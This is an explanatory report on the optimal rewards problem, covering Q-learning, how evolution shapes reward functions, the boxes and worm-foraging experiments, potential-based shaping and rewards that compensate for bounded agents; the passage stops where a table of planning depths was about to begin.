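# Evolution as a designer of reward functions, and the optimal rewards problem

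## Reward, learning and selection: the background

The optimal rewards problem is to find the reward signal that makes a particular learner, with all its limits, do best by some outside measure. Computer scientists and psychologists posed it at the end of the 2000s, with both artificial learners and animals in mind. An animal learns from pleasure, pain, hunger and interest. Over many generations, natural selection shaped which things cause these responses. The optimal rewards problem treats that history as a search over possible reward signals, scored by survival and reproduction. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the psychology of motivation, and genetics.

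### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. The learner, called the agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks one of the available actions, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent also receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to discover by trying which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

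"Over time" needs a definition, because an action can cost something now and pay later. The usual definition adds up all future rewards and shrinks each one by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

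Many agents of this kind keep running estimates of how much reward lies ahead, and choose by comparing the estimates. These estimates make up the value function. In Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, they form a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step the agent revises one entry:

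new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in the next state]

Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate. Barto, Singh and Lewis use this form of the update in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, with γ set to 0.99.

Suppose a young monkey finds a fig tree. At the foot of the tree it can climb, which brings a reward of 0. In the crown it can eat a fig, which brings a reward of 10 and ends the visit. Let α be 0.1, γ be 0.99, and every estimate start at 0. On the first visit climbing teaches the monkey nothing, since the reward is 0 and the crown has no value yet. Eating moves its own estimate to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. On the second visit the estimate for climbing rises to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.099, and the estimate for eating to 1.9. Later visits continue in the same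 way:

| Visits so far | Estimate for climbing | Estimate for eating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 6.51 |
| 50 | 9.57 | 9.95 |

With enough visits, the monkey's value estimates approach 9.9 for climbing and 10 for eating, even though climbing itself never brings any reward.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent stores a separate value for each action in each state, keeps sampling all of them, and shrinks its learning rate over time. A Q-learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, so that it keeps sampling every action. No animal meets these conditions, because it has only one life, it cannot try everything, and some actions would kill it. What a real learner achieves therefore depends a good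 deal on which events its reward signal responds to along the way.

### Reward, value and fitness

The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse: the sweetness of a fig, a monkey's liking for a particular tree, and the number of offspring the monkey leaves.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues say that reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to what psychologists call primary reward, which works through processes that evolution hard-wired because they matter for reproductive success. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the learner into a number. In the simplest account, this rule is fixed at birth, and a young mammal does not have to learn that sugar tastes good. A fixed rule can still give different numbers at different times because the state of the body is one of its inputs,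 so a fig is worth less to a full monkey than to a hungry one.

In ordinary speech, and for many psychologists, a reward is an object such as a fig, but in reinforcement learning it is the signal that the fig sets off. Singh and colleagues point out that in an animal this signal always arises inside the body. The learner is only the decision-making part of the animal, so its environment includes everything else, even the animal's own stomach and taste receptors.

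The monkey's liking for the tree is a matter of value, which it learned and can lose. If the tree stops bearing fruit, the monkey's estimate for looking for figs in its crown drops by a tenth on every wasted visit, from 10 to 9 to 8.1, and after seven visits it is below half its starting value. Sweetness stays as rewarding as before, and the monkey will come to like the next tree that supplies it. Psychologists call the tree a secondary reward, something neutral that becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary reward.

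The number of offspring measures fitness, the success of an animal's whole lifetime. It does not arrive at any particular moment and gives the animal no signal to learn from. Barto and colleagues stress that the discount factor γ, which determines how much weight the learner gives to future reward, belongs to the agent and is not part of fitness. In their simulations, food eaten stands in for offspring, and fitness is the lifetime total, calculated the same way whatever γ the agent used in learning.

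Reward, learned value and fitness can each change without the others. An artificial sweetener triggers reward without providing nutrition. A fruit tree that died over the winter keeps its learned value for a monkey until the monkey next visits it. A painless infection can lower fitness without producing any reward signal.

### Learning within a life, selection across lives

During its life, an animal searches for a good value function. Over many generations, different reward functions arise in a population, and some of them spread. This report calls the search within a lifetime the inner loop and the search across generations, which contains it, the outer loop.

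 The inner loop is learning from reward within one lifetime, and the outer loop is the slower change in the reward functions themselves.

Barto and colleagues hypothesise that the outer loop picks up regularities that hold across all the environments a kind of animal is likely to meet, while learning picks up what is true only of the environment where the animal lives. Sugar provides energy in nearly every forest, so monkeys benefit from inheriting a taste for it. The location of a good fig tree is useful only in one valley, and perhaps only for a few years, so each monkey has to learn it.

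The outer loop is easy to program. The program gives a candidate reward function to a newborn agent and places the agent in an environment drawn at random from some range. The agent learns for a whole lifetime, and the program scores that lifetime by the fitness measure. After many such lifetimes, the program averages the scores and moves on to the next candidate. The candidate with the highest average is the solution to the optimal rewards problem for that agent and that range of environments, or at least the best solution the search found.

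In nature, the candidate reward functions come from mutation and the reshuffling of genes, which produce animals with slightly different drives. The animals live, learn and leave different numbers of descendants, who inherit the drives. Writers who call natural selection an "outer optimizer" mean that this process does the job of the computer's outer loop, generating varied reward functions and keeping more copies of those whose bearers reproduce more.

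A programmer designing a reward function chooses a fitness measure and runs a search to raise it, whereas natural selection has no aim, and fitness only describes who left descendants. Selection also need not reach an optimum. It can only spread variants that mutation supplies, chance can wipe out a useful variant in a small population, a gene that improves one drive may spoil another, and the environment may change faster than the drives do. Barto and colleagues do not claim absolute optimality even for their deliberate computer search, and say that they care about reward functions that confer an advantage over others. The same caution applies even more strongly to natural selection.

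### Behaviour that no bodily need explains

Psychologists asked where rewards come from well before computer scientists did, because they were puzzled by animals that worked without being rewarded. Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into psychology in 1918, by analogy with a machine's power supply. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), Woodworth counted exploring among an animal's inborn tendencies and wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause". Clark Hull's much narrower theory came to dominate in the following decades.

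Hull held that all behaviour stems from the needs of survival and reproduction. In his theory, a shortage in the tissues produces a primary drive such as hunger or thirst, which energises behaviour, and behaviour that reduces the drive grows stronger. Anything that regularly precedes a reduction in a drive becomes rewarding through secondary reinforcement. Hull modelled the theory on how the body regulates its temperature and blood chemistry, where a departure from the normal range triggers a correction. The theory is simple, and engineers have found it convenient. Singh and colleagues, for example, describe artificial agents that monitor variables such as fuel level and temperature and are rewarded whenever one returns towards its normal range.

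Some animal behavior did not fit this account. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or other reward, and he argued for a separate drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues collect further cases. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals that lack nothing still prefer some foods to others and work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, adds G. B. Kish's 1955 finding that a light coming on can train an animal to make a response, much as food does.

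Two observations count against the defence of Hull that exploring may have become a secondary reward because it had often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with the relief of hunger. And a secondary reward fades unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without this. If a monkey liked puzzles only because they predicted food, its liking should decline with every puzzle that yielded none, as the value of the barren fig tree does. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, reviewing the evidence on exploration, also thought it increasingly unlikely that the behaviour derived from hunger, thirst, pain or sex.

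These experiments on monkeys and rats bear on where the motive comes from within one animal's life, but they do not show why a species should have it. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding because they contributed to reproductive success, for example by making an animal better at finding food and escaping danger later. This is a plausible inference from the usefulness of exploring, but the experiments did not test it directly.

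Psychologists call this kind of motivation intrinsic, meaning that the animal does something for its own sake, and contrast it with extrinsic motivation, where the animal acts for a separate outcome such as food. Hunger is as internal as curiosity, and curiosity needs an external object, so it is misleading to read the terms as a contrast between inside and outside the body. On the evolutionary account, intrinsic reward is primary, meaning that it is there from the start, and other things can become secondary rewards by predicting it.

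Researchers disagree about how fundamental the remaining difference between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation is. Baldassarre bases it on function and, in the central cases, on mechanism. In his account, extrinsic motivations track material resources such as food, while the main intrinsic ones track changes in what the brain knows. As a practical test, he notes that hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, whereas curiosity about a particular object tends to disappear for good once the animal has learned about it. Singh and colleagues deny that any sharp feature separates the two kinds. They see a continuum in how directly the rewarded activity leads to reproductive success, with eating near one end and play near the other. The two positions partly overlap, because Baldassarre also holds that extrinsic motivations bring their benefits at once and intrinsic ones later. But he adds a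 claim about mechanism, which an evolutionary argument about fitness alone cannot settle.

### Heritability

Selection can alter a drive only where animals inherit differences in it, so evidence about the outer loop often takes the form of a heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences among its members. It is a ratio of variances, a variance being the average squared distance from the mean:

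heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Suppose the amount of sugar water drunk by mice in a population has a variance of 20, of which 8 comes from genetic differences and 12 from everything else, such as early feeding, illness and measurement error. If the two sources are independent, the heritability is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. If all the mice had been genetically identical, the variance would have been 12.

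If mice with the same mix of genes were fed much less evenly, so that the non-genetic variance rose to 32, the heritability would fall to 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. The essay *Heritability* gives human height as a probable real example, with lower heritability in countries where many people are malnourished. Heritability therefore describes a population at a particular time and place, and is not the percentage of an individual's trait that genes caused.

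The same essay uses the number of arms a person has to show how much heritability can differ from the everyday meaning of "genetic". Genes build arms, and nearly everyone has two. Most of the little variation that exists probably comes from accidents, so the heritability is low. A taste for sugar could work the same way. If every mouse carried the same genes for it, the genetic variance would be 0 and so would the heritability, even if the genes had a strong effect on the taste and selection had strongly favored it in the past.

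High heritability can also mislead. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves, bullies and excludes red-haired children. Their test scores would suffer, and the genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence. The scores would be heritable, but the genes would affect them through other people's behaviour. Similarly, a heritable difference in how much an animal explores may come from its reward function, but it may also come from its eyesight, its strength or the way other animals treat it.

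## The optimal rewards problem and its first experiments

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalized the search over reward functions and ran the first experiments on it. A year later, the same three researchers and Jonathan Sorg restated the problem slightly more generally and added an experiment with a different kind of learner.

### The definition

In the 2010 version, the optimal reward function r* for an agent A is

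r* = argmax over r in R_A of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that A produces while it learns with r, in an environment that the program draws at random from a distribution P. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its memory and settings such as the learning rate.
- R_A is the set of candidate reward functions. A must be able to compute each of them from its own observations and actions.
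- P gives the probability of each environment that the agent might be born into.
- h is the complete record of observations and actions in one lifetime.
- F is the fitness function, which turns that record into a single number.
- E[F(h)] is the average fitness over many lifetimes, allowing for chance both in the choice of environment and in what happens there.
- argmax picks the r for which that average is highest.

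Suppose an animal is equally likely to be born in forest or in grassland. If its reward function rewards only food, the animal leaves 10 offspring in forest and none in grassland, an average of 5. If the function also rewards exploring, the animal leaves 7 in either place. The second reward function is the better solution because its average is higher, although an animal born in forest would leave more offspring with the first.

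The fitness-based reward, r_F, is given for the events counted in fitness, so the rewards over a lifetime add up to that lifetime's fitness. If fitness is the number of children, r_F is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Singh and colleagues require R_A to contain r_F, so the expected fitness of r*, the best member of R_A, cannot be lower than that of r_F. If no other candidate does better, r* is r_F.

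This guarantee follows from the definition, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. It holds on average over environments and for the true optimum, whereas a real search returns only the best candidate it tried. Experiments are needed to find out how large the gap is for a particular learner and what kind of reward function performs best.

F can be any function of the history. Much of the later work with neural networks restricted F to a sum of rewards that a designer wrote down. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended that version to more general measures of performance.

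### Food in boxes

The main experiment takes place in a 6 × 6 grid. Barriers divide it into four 3 × 3 rooms, with gaps that let the agent pass between them. Two of the grid's four corners each hold a box, and the program picks one of the six possible placements at random for each lifetime.

The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat. A closed box that the agent opens stays half-open for one step and then becomes fully open. A closed box always contains food, and the food escapes as soon as the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, so it stays open for ten steps on average. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, and the agent is hungry at all other times.

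The learner is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 and initial estimates chosen at random between −0.001 and 0.001. It takes a random action with probability ε. The learner's state includes the agent's location, but the reward functions depend only on hunger and the condition of the two boxes. Seven combinations of these can occur, and each candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 candidates. They tried each one with several learning rates and several values of ε, kept its best score, and reported averages over 200 sampled environments.

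They compared the best reward function overall with the best from two narrower classes. A fitness-based reward function has one value for being satiated and a lower value for being hungry, regardless of the state of the boxes. In a simple fitness-based reward function, the value for being hungry is 0.

The experiment had two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. Fitness had to stay at zero during those first 10,000 steps, so a reward function could help then only by leading the agent to learn something useful for later.

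The search produced these reward functions:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
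| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open and a negative reward at every other hungry step. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is −0.01, but it still encourages the agent to open boxes because the reward at every other hungry step is −0.05. An agent that opens a box therefore gets 0.04 more for that step than one that does not. The agent cannot end its life early, so adding the same constant to every reward changes the total for every policy by the same amount, and only the differences between rewards determine which policy is best.

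The constant does affect how fast the agent learns. If an agent's estimates all start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1, one hungry step with a reward of −0.05 lowers the estimate for the action it took to 0.1 × (−0.05) = −0.005. The estimates for untried actions are still 0, so the agent prefers one of those next time. Starting estimates that are too high make the agent explore efficiently, because each lower-than-expected reward leads it to try a new action. A simple fitness-based reward function cannot have this effect, since a hungry step gives a reward of 0 and the estimates barely change until the first meal. Singh and colleagues think this is probably why the best reward function beat the best simple one by a large margin. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) reported the same pattern for Q-learners in other small worlds, which learned faster from a penalty for each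 step than from a reward for reaching the goal.

The step condition separates the best reward function from the best fitness-based one more sharply. For the first 10,000 steps, the fitness-based agent loses 0.01 per step whatever it does, so it has no incentive to learn about boxes. Meanwhile, the agent with the best reward function learns where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them. When food arrives, its fitness immediately starts rising at a nearly constant rate. The fitness-based agent's fitness rises slowly at first and then faster, because it is only then learning that opening boxes leads to food. The 2009 paper reports a significance level of p < 10⁻⁵ for its comparisons between types of reward.

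The two agents also end up with different habits. The fitness-based agent mostly stays near one box, waits for it to close, opens it and eats. The other agent runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from both. This works better because the trip takes less than ten steps on average, which is usually quicker than waiting for a box to close. The higher reward for eating while the other box is open fits this habit, since the other box is most likely to be open if the agent has just come from there. Under some candidate reward functions, agents kept both boxes open for even longer than under the winning one, but they did not take the time to eat.

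### Worms in corridors

In 2010, Singh and colleagues added an experiment with an agent that plans ahead using a model of its world. The agent, drawn as a bird, lives for 10,000 steps in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors separated by walls. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, fitness rises by 1 and a new worm appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the same square.

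The agent decides from its current observation alone: its position, whether it is hungry, and whether a worm is on its square. It therefore can't rule out the place where it has just eaten, where the new worm never appears, or the ends it has checked since. It counts what has followed each action in each situation and uses the frequencies as probabilities. Until it has tried an action, it assumes that the action leaves it where it is. At every step it works out the best plan under this model and follows it, with no random exploration.

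The candidate reward functions had two parts:

r = β_F × φ_F + β_c × φ_c

The first feature, φ_F, is 1 when the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise. The second is φ_c = 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this situation. It is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. The weights β_F and β_c set how much each feature counts. Only their ratio and signs affect behaviour, so the search had to cover only the points on a circle, plus the case where both weights are zero and the agent acts at random.

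| Reward function | Weight for eating | Weight for actions not taken recently | Mean worms per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

On average over 200 sampled environments, the best agent ate a worm about every 24 steps and the random agent ate one about every 165. The agent rewarded only for food ate about one worm in its life.

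The reason lies in the agent's model. Suppose the agent finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now gives a probability of 1 that stepping onto that square leads to a worm. After it eats, the next worm appears in a different corridor, and none can return to the top one until the agent has eaten elsewhere. But the top corridor is the only place in its model that has held food, so it steps away and comes back. It finds nothing, and the probability drops to 1/2, then to 1/3 on the next visit, then to 1/4. The estimate never reaches 0, while the estimate for every place where it has found no food stays at 0, so the agent keeps returning to an empty square until its life ends.

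The best reward function does not correct the agent's model, which still predicts worms where the agent has found them before. But an action the agent has long neglected now gives a reward almost seven times the bonus for eating, so the agent soon leaves the empty square and searches the corridors systematically. The weight for eating still has to be positive, because otherwise the agent would eat a worm only if it had not eaten for a while. The agent has to keep exploring all its life because it must find out where each new worm is, whereas in most applications of reinforcement learning exploration ends once the learner knows enough. The next section explains how a reward function can make up for faults in planning and modelling.

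### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues base their continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic reward on these results. In the boxes experiment, a single search set the reward values for being satiated and for having a box half-open, using the same criterion for both. The first can't be identified as extrinsic and the second as intrinsic from the reward function alone, only from knowledge of the world around the agent.

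The other experiment in the 2009 paper is a case in between. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward function included some penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range around that value was useful. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it ate too rarely.

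In these two worlds, thirst and the urge to play with boxes both reward something that makes eating possible but does not itself count toward fitness, though most people would call the first motive extrinsic and the second intrinsic. Singh and colleagues extend the argument to food and sex, which they argue only predict evolutionary success, though better than childhood play does.

They also offer a reason why curiosity and similar motives seem so inward. A reward function has to work in every environment the animal might meet, and the animal's own body and memory are among the few things all those environments share. One such fact about the animal is how recently it did something, and the foraging search gave this nearly all the weight.

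The experiments leave open Baldassarre's claim that the main intrinsic motivations track changes in what the brain knows. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, which Barto and colleagues describe, the agent gets a reward when its predictions improve, but not merely for predicting correctly. No candidate reward function in the searches could respond to such improvement, so the searches could not show whether rewards for knowledge would emerge as a separate type. Singh and colleagues also give no measure of directness, so it is hard to place activities on the continuum except by judgement.

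### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Programmers often add rewards by hand to speed up learning, a practice called shaping, but this can go wrong. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a learner that has to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. If it earns extra reward for balancing, its best policy may be to ride in circles, since turning towards the goal risks a fall.

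In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), gives their formula for the extra reward on moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This F is the customary letter for the shaping reward and has nothing to do with fitness.) The potential Φ assigns a number to every state, like height on a map. The learner gains when it moves uphill and pays when it comes back down. Over a whole life the discounted extra rewards add up to

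γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀). The learner cannot change its starting state, so this sum is the same for every policy, and the policy that was best before is still best.

For the monkey and its fig tree, the potential could be 0 at the foot of the tree, 10 in the crown and 0 when the visit ends. Climbing then gives an immediate reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9 instead of 0, and eating gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The discounted total for the visit is 9.9, the same as without the extra reward, but the monkey learns on its first climb that climbing is good. If it climbs up and down without eating, it gets 9.9 and loses 10 one step later, for a discounted total of 9.9 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.

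Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner can get the same effect without any extra reward if Φ(s) is added to its initial estimate for every action in state s. If this learner and one that receives the shaping rewards have the same learning rate and go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. In the fig tree, with a learning rate of 0.1, the shaped learner's estimate for climbing rises by 0.1 × 9.9 = 0.99 on the first visit. The other learner gets no reward for climbing, but its estimate for eating in the crown starts at 10, so its estimate for climbing also rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 10 = 0.99. The added potential is the same for every action in a state, so it does not change the differences between their estimates. Any learner that chooses by those differences, including one that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random,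 will therefore behave identically in the two cases.

The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, as Wiewiora warned, because a learner whose starting estimates are too low can search for a goal for an extremely long time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's starting estimates even when the potential equals the true values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, since they require an identical sequence of experiences.

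The boxes experiment contains an example of shaping. If the potential has the same value k everywhere, the shaping reward is 0.99k − k = −0.01k on every step, or −0.005 when k = 0.5. The best fitness-based reward function in the constant condition gives 0.7 for being satiated and −0.005 for being hungry. This is the same as giving 0.705 for being satiated and 0 for being hungry, plus the shaping reward of −0.005 on every step. By Wiewiora's result, adding this shaping reward is equivalent to raising all the starting estimates by 0.5. So shaping can account for the whole advantage that a fitness-based reward function gains from its penalty for hunger.

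Potential-based shaping cannot account for the reward for opening boxes, because under such shaping no cycle gives a net gain. An agent collects the box reward every time a box is half-open, so it gains reward by repeatedly opening a box and letting it close.

Singh and colleagues argue that an optimal reward function needs this freedom to change the best policy. The effect of shaping wears off as the agent learns, because experience overwrites the starting estimates. In the step condition, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food. Shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same is also little use to an agent that never reaches that policy, and most agents in the boxes experiment did not live long enough to reach it. In the foraging experiment, the best plan under the agent's own model is to return to the empty square,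 and shaping would not change that.

Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough to produce the policy with the highest fitness if the agent had a long enough life, an unchanging environment and a learning method certain to converge. Even then, the agent's fitness would depend on its whole lifetime, including the time it spent learning.

The results are in tension with a rule in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, that designers should use the reward signal to tell a robot what to achieve, never how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues, including Barto, still think the rule is good advice for people who write reward functions by hand. Their own reward functions did contain knowledge about how to get food, but it came from an extensive search that scored reward functions by lifetime fitness.

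### How much the experiments can bear

The search could find a reward for playing with boxes only because Singh and colleagues let the reward functions depend on the condition of the boxes, which they say they did so that the search could encourage play. They included the feature for neglected actions in the foraging world because they expected exploration to help there. The search found only the sign and size of the reward for activities that people had already picked out as promising, so it would be too much to say that curiosity emerged from it. The result is still informative, since the search was free to set those rewards to zero or make them negative.

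The worlds also favoured the result. Singh and colleagues chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would beat waiting, and built the step condition so that the first half of life was useful only as preparation. The experiments therefore prove that in some worlds a reward for play beats a reward for food alone by a large margin. They do not show how common such worlds are, and they are not evidence that play evolved this way in any animal.

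The near-exhaustive search would be impractical in a larger problem. The constant condition needs 108 billion steps of simulation (54,000 candidates, each run for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps) for a single setting of the learning rate and ε. Even so, the 54,000 candidates are a small sample of the possibilities, since ten values for each of the seven situations would make 10 million. Singh and colleagues used their experience with the boxes world to decide which values to try. They said that efficiency was not their aim, and search methods that needed less computation came later.

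Tuning the learning rate and ε separately for every reward function made the comparison fair, because the fitness-based reward function was tested at its own best settings. It also tied the winning reward function to its settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that a reward function can fit one learning algorithm and its settings too closely. This is expected, because the definition of r* includes the agent A. The numbers in the boxes table therefore can't be applied to another learner without a new search.

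### A different question: can a reward express the goal?

The reward hypothesis, which also comes from Sutton, is easy to confuse with the optimal rewards problem. It holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and ask whether some reward function, giving a reward at each step, ranks policies in the same order as those preferences.

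They answer that such a reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The preferences must cover every pair of options, must not be circular, and must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one. Also, for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good. Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two different futures may scale the strength of the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. Some natural goals violate these axioms. For example, the goal that a taxi be as fast as possible while its average energy use stays under a cap can violate the third and fourth.

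Bowling and colleagues also cover the case where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning, citing the 2009 paper for that division. But their theorem is about whether a reward function expresses the goal, while the optimal rewards problem is about what a particular learner achieves with it. In the foraging world, a reward for eating worms and nothing else ranks lifetimes by the number of worms eaten, which is the designer's goal, yet an agent given this reward ate about one worm. The reward function that led the agent to eat 409 worms expresses the goal badly, because it can rank a lifetime with fewer worms but more varied actions above one with more worms.

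## How a reward function makes up for a learner's limits

The foraging agent that was rewarded only for worms went hungry because it could not remember where it had already looked, and adding a reward for neglected actions made up for its poor memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) extended this observation to bounded agents in general, meaning learners with limited foresight, memory, senses, model or lifetime. They argue that such an agent will often do better by its designer's measure if it pursues a reward that differs from that measure. The reward that helps depends on the agent's particular limit.

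### Two goals and six agents

Reinforcement learning usually uses the same reward to score the agent and to guide its learning. Sorg and colleagues separate these two uses. The designer wants the agent to get a high expected score on some measure, which represents fitness. The agent tries to maximize an internal reward that the designer chose for it. If that internal reward is fitness-based, the two goals coincide.

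The symbol θ stands for all the agent's other settings, such as its learning rate, planning depth and memory. A designer may fix θ by habit or search a bounded set of settings that the available computer can run. In principle, the designer could also search an unbounded set that contains every possible rule for turning a history into an action. Combined with two ways of choosing the reward, this gives six agents, each with the highest expected fitness possible under its restrictions:

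| | θ fixed by habit | Best θ in the bounded set | Best θ in the unbounded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
| Best available reward | D | E | F |

Writing ≤ for "scores no higher than", Sorg and colleagues order them as follows:

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E

The ordering follows from the definitions, because each step only adds options to the designer's search. It does not rank B against D, so a designer with time for only one search cannot use it to decide whether to tune the learner or the reward.

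The difference between B and C is the loss the bounds cause when the designer keeps the fitness-based reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E scores strictly higher than B in many environments, in which case a better reward would recover part of this loss. They could not test this directly because finding the best θ is intractable. Their experiments instead compare A with an approximation of D, which measures how much a new reward improves one particular learner. A designer who had tuned the learner first might gain less from a new reward.

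They also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from any reward other than the fitness-based one. The 2010 paper states this as a claim that E and F perform equally, but its argument, that unbounded agents can already maximize the designer's return, applies to C and F. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), restates the claim for C and F. This version is nearly true by the 2010 paper's definitions, because the unbounded set contains every rule for behaving, including whichever one F follows, so C can behave in the same way. A better reward can therefore help less as learners become less limited, which is relevant to AI systems as they grow stronger.

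The framework has one designer and one agent. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (Liu, Singh and colleagues) extends it to teams in which each member has its own reward, while the designer scores the team as a whole.

### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose a corridor has six cells, numbered from left to right. An agent starts in cell 1, and food lies in cell 6. At each step the agent moves left or right, but if it tries to move left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays where it is. The agent has a correct map and slightly prefers to get food sooner, but it plans only two moves ahead. When several plans look equally good, it picks one at random.

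If food is the only reward, every two-move plan from cells 1, 2 and 3 is worth 0, so the agent moves left or right at random. Getting from cell 1 to cell 2 takes 2 steps on average, because half the attempts hit the wall. Getting from cell 2 to cell 3 takes 4, because half the time the agent steps back and has to return, and getting from cell 3 to cell 4 takes 6 for the same reason. The food is then two moves away, so the agent can plan a path to it and arrives after 14 steps on average.

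Suppose the agent also earns a bonus of 0.01 × (1 − 1/c) for entering a cell, where c is the number of steps since it was last there, and the full 0.01 for a cell it has never visited. From cell 1, moving right twice earns 0.02, moving right and then back earns 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, and starting with a bump into the wall earns at most 0.01. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the agent keeps going right and reaches the food in 5 steps. In a corridor of 20 cells, it would take an average of 308 steps without the bonus and 19 with it.

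The bonus helps because it is always within two moves of the agent, while the food can be farther away. The bonus depends only on the agent's record of its own movements and contains no information about where the food is. This benefit isn't obvious in advance, because an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward will generally be bad at maximizing others.

Repeating the calculation for other planning depths gives:

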